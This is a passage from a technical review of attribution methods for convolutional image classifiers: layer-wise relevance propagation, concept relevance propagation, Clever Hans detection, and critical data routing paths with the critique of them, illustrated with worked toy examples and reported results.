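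They measured this effect on 200 images each for a six-layer network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They placed pairs of random relevance vectors at the top of each network, propagated both down, and computed their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. All the modified rules they tested reached at least 0.99, except the basic rule and DeepLIFT, a related method that tracks differences from a reference image. For z-plus in the six-layer network, the median was above 0.999999. On a photograph with a cat and a dog, VGG-16's rescaled z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were nearly indistinguishable.

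Negative relevance prevents the collapse. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues switched that off, it converged too. The composite that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended, which uses the basic rule near the output, only partly helps. On VGG-16, the fully connected layers no longer erase the class information, but convergence starts again in the convolutional layers. Changing the class can then change how strong one region of the map is relative to another, but not which details the map highlights within a region. On ResNet-50, the composite doesn't help, because the last convolutional maps are only 7 × 7 and the windows soon cover all of them.

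Sixt and colleagues said that contrastive LRP and contrastive excitation backpropagation don't solve the problem either. In the two-neuron stack, subtracting the two traces after three layers gives +0.4 percentage points on the left and −0.4 on the right. The signs are right, and the picture looks clear after rescaling, but it shows only the small part of the relevance that still differs between the two traces. This may be why contrastive maps separate a zebra from an elephant so well, since the animals stand in different places and differences in location persist longest in a convolutional network. If so, such images are an easy case.

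Under z-plus, the neurons on the paths for two classes will tend to differ near the output and overlap more towards the pixels. A large overlap in the early layers may therefore come from the rule and be weak evidence about the network.

### Replies to the randomisation test

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, defended methods that fail the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants do poorly on tests that randomise the weights, but they are better than gradient methods at predicting which patches will lower the score when covered. Binder and colleagues blamed the randomisation test for this conflict and gave two reasons.

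Their first argument concerns SSIM, the similarity index. It contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between corresponding patches of two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. For two maps of pure random noise the covariance is about zero, so the index is tiny, and noise passes the test with top marks. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which would explain why noisy gradient maps do so well.

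Their second argument is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of still water, no upper layers, trained or random, can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the water blank before and after randomisation. Channels with large activations will also probably still contribute strongly after the layers above them are randomised. In one example, Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 from layer 12 upwards, and the lake, the grass and the skin stayed irrelevant while faces and outlines stayed relevant. In ResNet-34, randomising a single layer often left the class scores strongly correlated with the old ones, because skip connections carry the signal around that layer. When the output changes this little, a good explanation should not change much either.

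These are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test, which is all Binder and colleagues claimed. They accepted that explanations should depend on the weights. But randomisation isn't the only evidence against z-plus. Comparing two classes in one intact network involves no random weights, and noise can lower SSIM but can't raise it to nearly 1. The argument about the lake does apply to two classes, since both maps should leave the water blank, but the lower layers respond to both the zebra and the elephant. Guided Backpropagation's success in Gu and colleagues' patch test suggests another explanation for the conflict between the evaluations, which is that a map scores well when patches are covered mostly by finding the main object.

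Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, proposed that z-plus and Guided Backpropagation maps show the input information that the network has let through, rather than each pixel's importance for a class. A neuron is active only if its weight vector points to the same side as its input, so a backward rule that drops the negative terms adds up weight vectors that all lean towards the input, and the sum resembles the input. For one hidden layer with enough neurons and random weights that favour no direction, Zheng and colleagues proved that the result is approximately the image itself. A trained network blocks much of the background in the forward pass, so the outline of the main object remains. This partly agrees with Gu and colleagues' explanation, since the set of active neurons is the same for every class.

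Zheng and colleagues tested their explanation against alternatives on VGG-16. They reasoned that if convergence alone explained the maps, no change to the top layers would affect them. Random weights had little effect, but the map lost much of its content when they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a fully connected layer. The second result is not decisive, because weight matrices with so many zeros may not meet the conditions of the convergence theorem. They also propagated only the largest 10% of activations, and then only the smallest 10% of the non-zero ones. When they started from the higher layers, the two maps were practically the same, which is evidence against the idea that large activations explain why the maps are so stable.

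### Brain scans with a known answer

All of these evaluations lack a ground truth, because nobody knows which pixels the network used. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) built a ground truth from about 45,000 brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large health study. They trained networks to predict measurements of a single brain structure, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus. These measurements are correlated across the brain, so a network could estimate one structure from another. To prevent this, they removed the variation that each measurement shared with other structures. As a check, they deleted the target structure from the scans, and the networks could then predict almost nothing. Strong relevance outside the target structure is therefore an error in the explanation.

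LRP with its standard composites had a high false-positive rate, meaning that it often gave high relevance to regions that could not have informed the prediction. This held for several sets of rules. The false relevance tended to appear at high-contrast boundaries, such as the edges of the fluid-filled ventricles. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, consistently located the right structures. On ImageNet photographs, with the two-dimensional version of the same network, LRP did well and outperformed SmoothGrad.

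The networks in this test mostly predicted a single number, so the result concerns false relevance in general, not confusion between classes. Siegel and colleagues did not conclude that LRP is unsound. Multiplying each input by its gradient, which is equivalent to the basic rule, performed well on the same scans. They suspect that the problem comes from the alpha-beta and z-plus rules in the composites, which favour strong edges and discount negative contributions. Other researchers had chosen the settings for these rules partly because they locate objects well in photographs.

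## A bird on a branch: following relevance through chosen hidden channels

Contrastive traces make a map specific to a class, but the map still shows only where the evidence is. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an LRP map marks the head, with its black eye and red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the network responded to the stripe's colour or its shape, or how much the head mattered compared with the spotted feathers. Comparing species doesn't help either, because the maps mark the head or upper body of almost every bird.

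Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues split such a map by hidden channel in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (preprint 2022, journal publication 2023). Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), lets relevance pass only through channels the user has chosen. This produces a map for a class and a channel together, which they call a conditional relevance map. They use "concept" to mean whatever pattern a channel has learned to respond to.

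### Masking the backward pass

CRP runs LRP from a class score down to the layer that contains the chosen channels. There it sets the relevance of all other channels to zero, and then it carries on to the pixels. In the notation used for LRP, the message from neuron $j$ in layer $l$ to its input $i$ becomes

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \cdot \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc} \cdot R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

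Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ lists the choices made in higher layers, including the class, and $\theta_l$ lists the channels to keep in layer $l$. $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if $j$ is the channel $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum either passes a neuron's relevance on or blocks it. In a convolutional layer, it does this for a whole channel, at all positions. Ordinary LRP does the same at the output, where it keeps one class and blocks the rest.

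In the small network from the first section, class A has a score of 12, of which h1 receives 9 and h2 receives 3. Keeping only h1 blocks the 3 units that would have gone through h2:

| Hidden neurons kept | x1 | x2 | x3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both (ordinary LRP) | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Only h1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Only h2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two conditional maps add up to the ordinary one. If the rules conserve relevance, each conditional map also sums to the relevance of its hidden neuron. This sum can show that a channel has more relevance than the picture suggests. In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, the map for "dog" is strongest around the dog's eye, but a fur channel has more total relevance than an eye channel. The fur's relevance is spread over many pixels, so none of them stands out.

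Masks in different layers combine like "and", and several channels in the same layer combine like "or". Keeping h1 in the hidden layer and x2 in the input layer leaves 3 units, the relevance of the path x2 – h1 – A. CRP can therefore measure a single path, or a bundle of paths, without listing the others.

The class has a limited effect on a conditional map. For class B, h1 has relevance 3, and its map is 2, 1 and 0, the same pattern as for A at a third of the strength. Below the mask, the shares $z_{ij}/z_j$ come from the forward pass, so they are the same for every class. A real channel covers many positions, and the class can change how relevance is distributed among them, but much of the class-specific information is in the amount and sign of the channel's relevance.

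Masking also doesn't stop z-plus traces from converging in the layers below. Achtibat and colleagues used composites of rules, which in their user study combined the epsilon, z-plus and flat rules. Maps for two channels may therefore look more alike than the channels are. This happened with Gu and colleagues' LRP maps for eight hidden neurons, though the risk is probably smaller in a convolutional layer.

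### The bee eater's graph

VGG-16 correctly classified a photograph of a bee eater, a brightly coloured bird. Achtibat and colleagues examined channel 102 in the last of the network's thirteen convolutional layers (features.28 in the software). They labelled the channel "animal on branch" after looking at the images for which it was most relevant, and then asked which channels in the two layers below had contributed to it.

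To answer this, one needs the relevance that passes between two channels. An upper channel $j$ has a neuron at each position $(p,q)$, a lower channel $i$ has one at each position $(u,v)$, and the messages between them are summed over all pairs of positions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_{u,v} \sum_{p,q} R_{(u,v,i) \leftarrow (p,q,j)}$$

The width of an edge in the graph shows this sum relative to the other inputs. Suppose the upper channel has relevance 6 at one position and 4 at another, and passes 3 and 1 of these to a lower channel. The lower channel receives 4 of the 10 units, so its edge is marked 40%. If the messages were +3 and −3 instead, they would cancel and the edge would vanish.

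The graph keeps the two strongest inputs at each step. Relevance from "animal on branch" goes to channels in features.26 and features.24 with labels such as "wood (horizontal)", "brown, knobby", "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". So some of the evidence concerns the branch and some concerns the feathers. Another animal on another branch could activate channel 102 through different lower channels, so the graph describes this image and not the channel in general.

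The second step needs extra backward passes. A single pass from channel 102 gives the relevance of every channel in features.24, but each value combines the relevance that arrived through all the channels of features.26. Achtibat and colleagues therefore run a separate pass for each selected channel in features.26, with all the others masked. Each masked pass counts only the relevance that came through the selected channel, which avoids the gap that opens when a method picks the most relevant neurons in each layer independently. The search is still greedy, because it follows the strongest inputs at each step and can miss a strong path that starts with a weaker one.

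A similar graph for a leopard starts from a channel labelled "animal in dry grassland". Most of its relevance goes to lower channels for leaves, grass and straw, and some goes to a channel for spots. Some of this channel's evidence for "leopard" therefore comes from the background, which may be a sensible cue or a misleading one depending on where the network is used.

### Choosing the images that name a channel

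People assign labels like "animal on branch" by looking at example images, so the labels depend on how the examples are chosen. The usual method is activation maximisation, which selects the images that activate a channel most. Achtibat and colleagues instead select the images in which the channel has the most relevance for a class, and call this relevance maximisation. Both methods can rank images by the channel's total activation or relevance over all positions, or by its highest value at any single position.

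A strongly active channel can have no relevance. Suppose a neuron in the next layer has a positive weight for one channel and a negative weight for another. An image that activates both channels strongly may leave this neuron inactive, so that it passes no relevance back to either channel. Activation maximisation would still select the image for both. In one channel of a ResNet, the neurons' average activation and average relevance had a correlation of only 0.111.

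A channel's apparent role depends on whether it is judged by activation or by relevance. Channel 350 of VGG-16's features.26 was most active on brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes, but most relevant for the classes alligator, limousine and crocodile. In the top alligator image, it ranked second in its layer by relevance, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the ambulance image that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8%. The channel responds to coarse patterns, which the network mostly uses to recognise reptile skin.

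Choosing example images by relevance is also less sensitive to whether a channel's values are summed or only the highest is used. For a channel that served mainly to recognise bow ties and neckties, the summed activation selected pictures of round orange shapes, while the highest activation selected ties. With relevance, both the sum and the maximum selected ties. Across the layers of VGG-16, the sets of images chosen by sum and by maximum overlapped more for relevance than for activation.

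Choosing examples by relevance has drawbacks. Any error in the propagation rule affects which examples are chosen, so they can't serve as an independent check on the rule. They also leave out inputs that activate a channel without contributing to ordinary predictions, and these might matter to someone looking for unusual or manipulated inputs. Achtibat and colleagues recommend looking at examples chosen by activation as well.

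### One channel with several meanings

One objection to naming channels is that a channel may respond to several unrelated things, as channel 350 does with "cars and coarse patterns". When such a channel is a node in a graph, its label may describe a role that is irrelevant to the image being analyzed.

CRP partly solves this problem by choosing the examples separately for each class. Channel 457 in features.28 had high relevance for strawberries, ambulances and hens. The examples for each class show red berries, red stripes and the red skin on a hen's head, so the channel detects red. Another channel, relevant to thimbles, chain mail and a speckled bird called the limpkin, detects regular dots. Each of these channels had one meaning and was confusing only when examples from different classes were mixed. Separating by class won't help if a channel has two meanings within one class.

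The lower-level paths offer another way to separate a channel's meanings. In the small network, an image with x1 = 3 and x2 = 0 and another with x1 = 0 and x2 = 3 both give neuron h1 an activation of 3 and a relevance of 9 for class A, so neither number distinguishes them. But all 9 units of relevance go to x1 in the first image and to x2 in the second. One could therefore group a channel's example images by the lower channels that received its relevance, and treat each group as a separate meaning. The groups would inherit the propagation rule's errors, and two groups might turn out to be variants of the same thing. In the graph for a green lizard, for example, the channel for "lizard legs and heads" drew on some lower channels that marked the head and others that marked the legs, and it isn't obvious whether that makes one concept or two.

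Conversely, several channels can appear to serve the same function. In a VGG-16 with batch normalisation (a step that rescales each channel's values), four channels all responded to buttons or keys. On an image of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance for the correct class, a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. On an image of a laptop, the signs were nearly opposite. Selecting a critical path by activation would not have distinguished these channels, while relevance showed which of them favoured the class. These negative values would not appear if z-plus were used throughout.

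Some explanations remain unclear. For a koala, the maps for several of the most relevant channels highlighted the face, but neither the maps nor the example images showed what the channels detected there. Achtibat and colleagues attribute such failures to vague or mixed concepts, redundant channels, and example sets with too little variety.

### Testing the scores by switching channels off

A graph can look convincing even if the network hardly depends on the channels in it. Achtibat and colleagues tested the channel scores on 250 randomly chosen images that VGG-16 classified with a probability above 50%. For each image, they ranked the 512 channels in features.28 by relevance, set their activations to zero one after another, and recorded the class's remaining output.

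On average, switching off the 14 most relevant channels removed 85% of the output, and switching off 20 removed 95%. When the least relevant channels were switched off first, the network's confidence stayed high until only a handful of channels remained. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the channels with negative relevance go first and removing them usually raises the output.

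The top 58 channels were needed to hold 85% of the relevance, about four times as many as were needed to remove 85% of the output. A path that adds neurons until they hold a fixed share of the relevance may therefore be much larger than the set of neurons whose removal breaks the prediction. The test supports plain LRP as much as CRP, because the ranking needs no masks below the output. The test doesn't check whether a conditional map marks the right pixels.

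### Can people use the maps to spot a false cue?

Achtibat and colleagues ran a user study in September 2022 with a false cue they had planted, a black border 9 pixels wide around images of 224 × 224 pixels. They fine-tuned one VGG-16 on images in which only 30 classes had the border, so it learned to use the border as evidence. They trained a second VGG-16 with the border on every image, and it learned to ignore the border. Cropping the border lowered the class score by an average of 31.2% for the test images shown from the first network and 0.3% for those from the second.

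The team recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. The methods were LRP, CRP, Integrated Gradients (which averages gradients between a baseline and the image), SHAP (which hides and reveals regions of the image), and Grad-CAM (which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer). Each person saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction.

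| Method | Correct answers | Confidence | Perceived clarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

Guessing would give 50%. The participants with CRP did significantly better than every other group, although they found their explanations the least clear. The most confident group did hardly better than chance. The CRP group recognised 89.1% of the cases where the border mattered, but wrongly said it mattered in 27.4% of the cases where it didn't.

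The CRP explanations showed the four most relevant channels, each with maps, example images and a suggested text label, so the comparison was not between maps alone. Software wrote the labels, and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary. The text may account for some of the advantage. Participants also knew which cue to look for, which is much easier than finding an unsuspected one.

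### Watermarks and other wrong reasons

A classifier that gives the right answer for the wrong reason is often called a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated cues. Achtibat and colleagues found a case in VGG-16 with batch normalisation. For an image of a safe, the LRP map marked a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a faint watermark. To find the channels responsible, they summed each channel's conditional relevance within this band. The images that activated these channels most strongly suggested that the channels respond to thin white strokes, such as whiskers and spider webs, but the images in which the channels were most relevant mostly showed written characters.

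They then switched off the 20 channels with the most relevance in the band. The watermark had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without it. A trace can therefore show that a network used an irrelevant feature without showing that its answer depends on that feature.

Achtibat and colleagues also searched in the other direction, looking for other classes in which one of the channels, number 361, had high relevance. The classes for whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers all included images with similar watermarks, many of them hard to see. But the channel also helped detect a puma's whiskers and actual spider webs. Deleting it would remove legitimate evidence too, so they suggest correcting only the affected classes.

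This procedure starts with a person looking at one suspicious map. To search a whole dataset for false cues, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups the relevance maps of many images by similarity. A person then decides whether each group reflects a valid strategy or a false cue. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested how well this works in difficult conditions, using ordinary LRP maps rather than conditional ones.

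They planted false cues in synthetic and real image datasets, with little training data and a very strong correlation between cue and class. The correlation was also present in the validation data, as it would be if a hospital had collected all its scans in the same way. They compared five ways of correcting a network that had learned the cue:

| Method | What it changes | Needs labels showing which images have the cue |
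| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on a small balanced set | Yes |
| Group DRO | Trains for the worst-performing group of images | Yes |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue's direction from a hidden layer | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction during training | Yes |
| Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) | Adds images changed just enough to flip the decision | No |

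Delzer and Bender ran each method that needs such labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. The methods that use explanations (the last three in the table) generally did better than the other two, and CFKD improved generalisation most consistently. Bender also led the 2023 work that introduced CFKD, so this comparison is not fully independent.

SpRAy struggled when the features were complex and when very few images broke the link between cue and class. Correction depends most on those images, but their maps may be too few to form a recognisable group. Having so few of these images also made the validation data unreliable for choosing settings. Grouping images by the relevance of their hidden channels might separate cues that share a location, but there would still be very few counterexamples.

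### Relevant to the network, or to the truth?

CRP also works on data other than photographs. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) applies it to a convolutional network that reads 512-letter stretches of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible the DNA is in twelve cell types. Accessible DNA is often active. Channels in such a network should respond to motifs, short patterns that regulatory proteins bind to, but people can't recognise a motif in a relevance map the way they can recognise a bird.

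The study therefore adds a statistical test to decide which channels are worth examining. The test checks whether a channel's relevance for a cell type helps predict the measured accessibility beyond what the rest of the layer provides. It starts with large groups of correlated channels and moves to smaller ones only if the larger group passes, while limiting the chance of even one false selection. It selected 112 of the 352 channels in five layers. Many of the patterns these channels responded to matched known motifs of proteins active in the corresponding cell types, although the network had received no information about motifs.

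A simulation in the same work shows why high relevance isn't enough to identify useful channels. The simulated network used sixteen channels, of which eight detected motifs that affected the outcome and eight were shortcuts. Picking the eight channels with the highest relevance found only about half of the useful ones and included at least one shortcut in almost every run. The conditional maps of the shortcuts showed motifs as clean as those of the useful channels.

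The test could also wrongly select a shortcut. With enough data, this happened when the shortcut's motif tended to occur together with a real motif that the network ignored, because the shortcut then carried information about the outcome. A watermark could pass the test for the same reason if it is as common on photographs of safes in the test images as in the training images.

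## Critical data routing paths: does a sparse path carry the evidence?

Concept relevance propagation finds important channels by dividing a class score among them. One can also find a path by switching off as many channels as possible while keeping the network's prediction for an image the same. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) does this with learned gates. The channels whose gates stay above zero form the image's critical data routing path.

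By construction, such a path is enough to give the same answer, but the network may not have relied on those channels when it first processed the image. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) showed in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that a path found by elimination can consist mostly of neurons that were silent in the original run.

### One gate per channel

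The gate $\lambda_k$ multiplies the whole feature map of channel $k$, so 0 switches the channel off and 1 leaves it unchanged. For a single image, the method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the gates, by gradient descent, to minimise

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the original and gated networks, respectively, assign to class $i$. The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. It doesn't use the image's true label, so the method can also trace a wrong prediction. The second term is $\gamma$ times the sum of the gates, which pushes them towards zero. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.05. They ruled out negative gates because these would reverse the sign of a channel's activations and feed the next layer values it doesn't normally receive.

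In the small network with hidden neurons h1 and h2, the loss for class A's image works out as follows:

| Gates for h1 and h2 | Probability of A | Cross-entropy | Price of the gates | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 (original) | 99.75% | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.117 |
| 0 and 1 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.050 | 0.743 |
| 1 and 0 | 99.75% | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.067 |
| 0.75 and 0 (minimum) | 98.9% | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.060 |

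Closing h2's gate leaves the softmax output unchanged, because h2 adds 3 to both class scores and the softmax depends only on the difference between them. LRP gave h2 a quarter of A's relevance, so the two methods disagree even in a network of two hidden neurons. Neither is wrong, because the gates keep the neurons that preserve A's lead over B, while LRP divides A's score among the neurons that contribute to it.

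Wang and colleagues start every gate at 1 and take 30 gradient steps, keeping each gate between 0 and 10. Gates may exceed 1 so that the surviving channels can make up for the missing ones. Among the sets of gates that leave the top class unchanged, the method keeps the one with the lowest loss. If every set changes the top class, the method resets all the gates to 1 and counts the whole network as the path.

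Concatenating the gates gives a vector with one number per channel. AlexNet's five convolutional layers give 1,152 numbers and VGG-16's thirteen give 4,224. In ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues put gates only on the outputs of its 16 blocks, which still gives 15,104. The vector doesn't record where in the image a channel was active, or which channels fed which. Later researchers complained that computing the vector for each image takes too long and that such long vectors generalise poorly to new attacks, and built a different detector.

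### What the gates kept

On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, most gates closed. A network's top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among its five most probable classes:

| Network | Channels kept | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, path only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 22.4% | 78.65% | 77.21% |
| VGG-16 | 13.5% | 89.99% | 88.54% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.0% | 92.58% | 89.14% |

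The accuracy of the top prediction can't change, because the method accepts only gates that preserve that prediction. For comparison, Wang and colleagues deleted VGG-16's least active channels, 2% at a time, until the top prediction changed. They could delete only about 11% of the channels. The comparison favours the gates somewhat, because they can amplify the remaining channels and can recover if the prediction changes for a few steps.

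They then tested the paths in the full network by switching off the channels with the largest gates. Removing the top 1% of an image's path, about six of VGG-16's 4,224 channels, lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 percentage points, and removing the whole path brought it close to zero. The network clearly needs these channels, but the experiment did not include removing the same number of channels at random. The first comparison suggests that VGG-16 tolerates little deletion of any kind, since losing the weakest 11% was enough to change a typical prediction.

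The gates also depend on the class, more strongly in layers closer to the output. Wang and colleagues clustered the validation images by their gates, one layer at a time and without using the labels, and checked how well the clusters matched the true classes. The match improved steadily over VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers. In a two-dimensional plot of the gates, the classes were already fairly distinct at the tenth layer.

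Within a class, the full vectors reflected how the photographs were composed. For the tench, a freshwater fish, one group showed it from the side, another showed crouching anglers holding their catch, and a third contained awkward cases, including a rotated photograph. Wang and colleagues asked 400 online workers to compare groupings for 100 classes. The workers found the grouping by gates more consistent than one by VGG-16's last pooled activations in 52% of comparisons, and less consistent in 22%. The result was nearly even, at 38% to 35%, against a grouping by the gates of an earlier method, the Feedback Network.

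### Separating adversarial images from clean ones

Wang and colleagues made adversarial examples by changing an image in ten small steps, each making a chosen target class more probable. When they turned a tabby cat into a "car wheel", the altered image's gates resembled the original's in the lower layers and those of real car wheels in the upper layers. When the target was "tiger cat", the paths of the two classes overlapped so much that the change in path was hard to see.

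To detect adversarial images, Wang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on the gate vectors of clean and adversarial images. The best, gradient boosting, reached an AUROC of 0.905 on VGG-16 when trained on one image per class and its adversarial version, and 0.915 with ten images per class. In the supplement, gradient boosting with ten images per class reached 0.785 on AlexNet and 0.935 on ResNet-50. A larger VGG-16 test there, on all 50,000 validation images, gave 0.908 to 0.929 depending on the classifier.

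These figures apply to one attack, which produced both the training and test examples and always targeted a randomly assigned class. Wang and colleagues left out untargeted attacks because these usually change the prediction to a class similar to the original, and the paths of similar classes are hard to tell apart. They also didn't test an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the gates and tries to keep them looking normal.

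### A neuron that takes over

Khakzar and colleagues did not dispute that gated networks reproduce the output, but they objected that many different sets of neurons can do so, including sets that had no part in the original computation.

Two neurons are enough to show this. Suppose an image contains a signal $s = 3$. Neuron u copies the signal, and neuron v is a backup that u suppresses:

$$u = \max(0, s), \qquad v = \max(0, s - 2u), \qquad \text{output} = u + v$$

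In the original run, u is 3, v is 0 and the output is 3, all of it from u. Switching u off ends its suppression of v, so v rises to 3 and the output is still 3.

| Neurons left on | u | v | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both (original run) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only u | 3 | off | 3 |
| Only v | off | 3 | 3 |

Either neuron is sufficient, but only u produced the original output. A method that selects one neuron that preserves the output could therefore choose either.

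Khakzar and colleagues call a neuron dead if its activation is zero for the image in question, even if it responds to others. They argue that a dead neuron can't carry evidence, because in a ReLU network a positive activation means that a feature is present and zero means that it is missing. They also prove that a dead neuron's Shapley value is zero. This value is the average change in output when one adds the neuron to each possible subset of the other neurons in its layer. The proof uses zero to represent absence, so adding a neuron whose activation is already zero changes nothing. A path that treats a dead neuron as active therefore describes a state the network was not in for that image. This is true even if inactivity can also be informative, as when an inactive "car" neuron is part of the reason a network doesn't predict "car".

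To show that this can happen in a real network, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a pruning algorithm to find such paths. It scores each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient, deletes the lowest-scoring neurons that aren't dead, recomputes the scores, and repeats. An ordinary pruning algorithm would delete the dead neurons first, because their score is zero. This one skips them, and some become active when the neurons that suppressed them are deleted. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the neurons were left. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been dead before pruning.

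That figure shows only what can happen when paths are selected by elimination, because the algorithm was designed to produce this failure. When Khakzar and colleagues ran Wang and colleagues' method, about 8% of the top tenth of neurons had originally been dead. The method's paths also overlapped considerably with paths chosen by contribution. Khakzar and colleagues concluded that the method's paths still roughly contain the critical neurons, which would explain why the earlier study found meaningful patterns in them.

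The outcome depended on the starting value of the gates, which Wang and colleagues hadn't discussed. With random starting values between 0 and 1, the paths differed much more from the set of originally active neurons than when every gate started at 1. The loss probably explains this. When every gate is 1, the gated network's output equals the original, so the first term of the loss has zero gradient and every gate shrinks by the same amount at the first step. In a ReLU network without biases, scaling all channels in a layer equally leaves the same neurons active. Random gates scale the channels unequally from the start, which can activate neurons that were inactive.

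Counting dead neurons also understates the problem. If two active neurons both support a class and either would be enough on its own, the penalty on open gates favours closing one of them. The remaining path contains no dead neurons, but it omits one of the two neurons that produced the score.

### Choosing neurons by their contribution

Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking neurons by how much they contributed to the original output $\Phi(x)$ and keeping the top ones. Their simpler measure, NeuronMCT, approximates the change in output when one sets neuron $j$'s activation $a_j$ to zero:

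$$c_j = \left| a_j \, \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

In a ReLU network, this equals the size of the neuron's relevance under the basic LRP rule, although Khakzar and colleagues derived it from the effect of removing the neuron. It is always zero for a dead neuron.

The approximation can differ a lot from the effect of actually removing a neuron. In the two-neuron example, u's exact contribution by removal is zero, because v becomes active in its place and the output doesn't change. The formula gives u a contribution of 3 and v a contribution of 0, because the gradient treats v as permanently inactive. Here the approximation is better than exact removal at identifying which neuron produced the output.

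The second measure, NeuronIntGrad, applies Integrated Gradients to hidden neurons, raising a layer's activations from zero to their actual values in 50 steps. The contributions of a layer's neurons add up to the difference between the original output and the output with the whole layer set to zero. Khakzar and colleagues use this property to justify ranking neurons from all layers in a single list and applying one cut-off. As with layer-by-layer selection, the chosen neurons need not form connected chains.

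To see what the paths had retained, they generated images that maximised the network's response with only the neurons on a path operating. For a photograph of figs, contribution-based paths with 2% of the neurons produced recognisable figs. Elimination-based paths produced something like noise, except when the gates had started at 1. For a photograph of a bird, the top neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to the bird's eye under both contribution measures, and to feathers under the gates that started at 1. These illustrations each come from a single photograph, but they agree with the dead-neuron counts.

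### From a path to a pixel map

A contribution-based path can be turned into a map of the input image. Wang and colleagues set everything outside the path to zero, which allows inactive neurons to become active. Khakzar and colleagues freeze each neuron outside the path at its original activation, so the neurons on the path also keep their original values. They then compute the pathway gradient, which is the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels through the selected neurons only. The masking resembles that of concept relevance propagation, but uses gradients in place of relevance.

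In the small network, the full gradient of A's score with respect to (x1, x2, x3) is (3, 4, 2). If the path contains only h1, then h2 becomes a constant and the pathway gradient is (3, 3, 0).

Khakzar and colleagues proved that the frozen network is locally linear if every selected neuron is active. This means that there is some distance $\epsilon$ around the image within which the gradient stays constant. A ReLU neuron changes its behaviour only when its summed input $z_j$ crosses zero, and to a first approximation the image is $|z_j| / \lVert \nabla_x z_j \rVert$ away from that point. The smallest of these distances over all selected neurons gives $\epsilon$:

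$$\epsilon = \min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_j \rVert}$$

Both contribution measures select only active neurons as long as the cut-off is above zero, so $z_j$ is positive for each selected neuron and $\epsilon$ is greater than zero.

Local linearity can't show that a path is critical, because the proof works for any set of active neurons, important or not. The full network is also linear in some neighbourhood of the image, unless a neuron lies exactly at zero. Freezing neurons removes many switching points and can enlarge this neighbourhood, but the proof gives no minimum size. The same argument can't be used for paths that contain dead neurons.

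To test the maps, Khakzar and colleagues removed pixels, starting with the lowest-scoring, and measured how much the output changed. The change should be small if the map correctly identifies the pixels that don't matter. In another test, called remove and retrain, they deleted the highest-scoring pixels from the images and retrained the network. If it learned the task just as well, the deleted pixels can't have been essential. The figures below are areas under the resulting curves, and lower is better in all three columns. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs, and CIFAR-10 consists of small images in ten classes.

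| Map | Remove and retrain, CIFAR-10 | Remove and retrain, Birdsnap | Lowest-scoring pixels first, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 | 0.046 |
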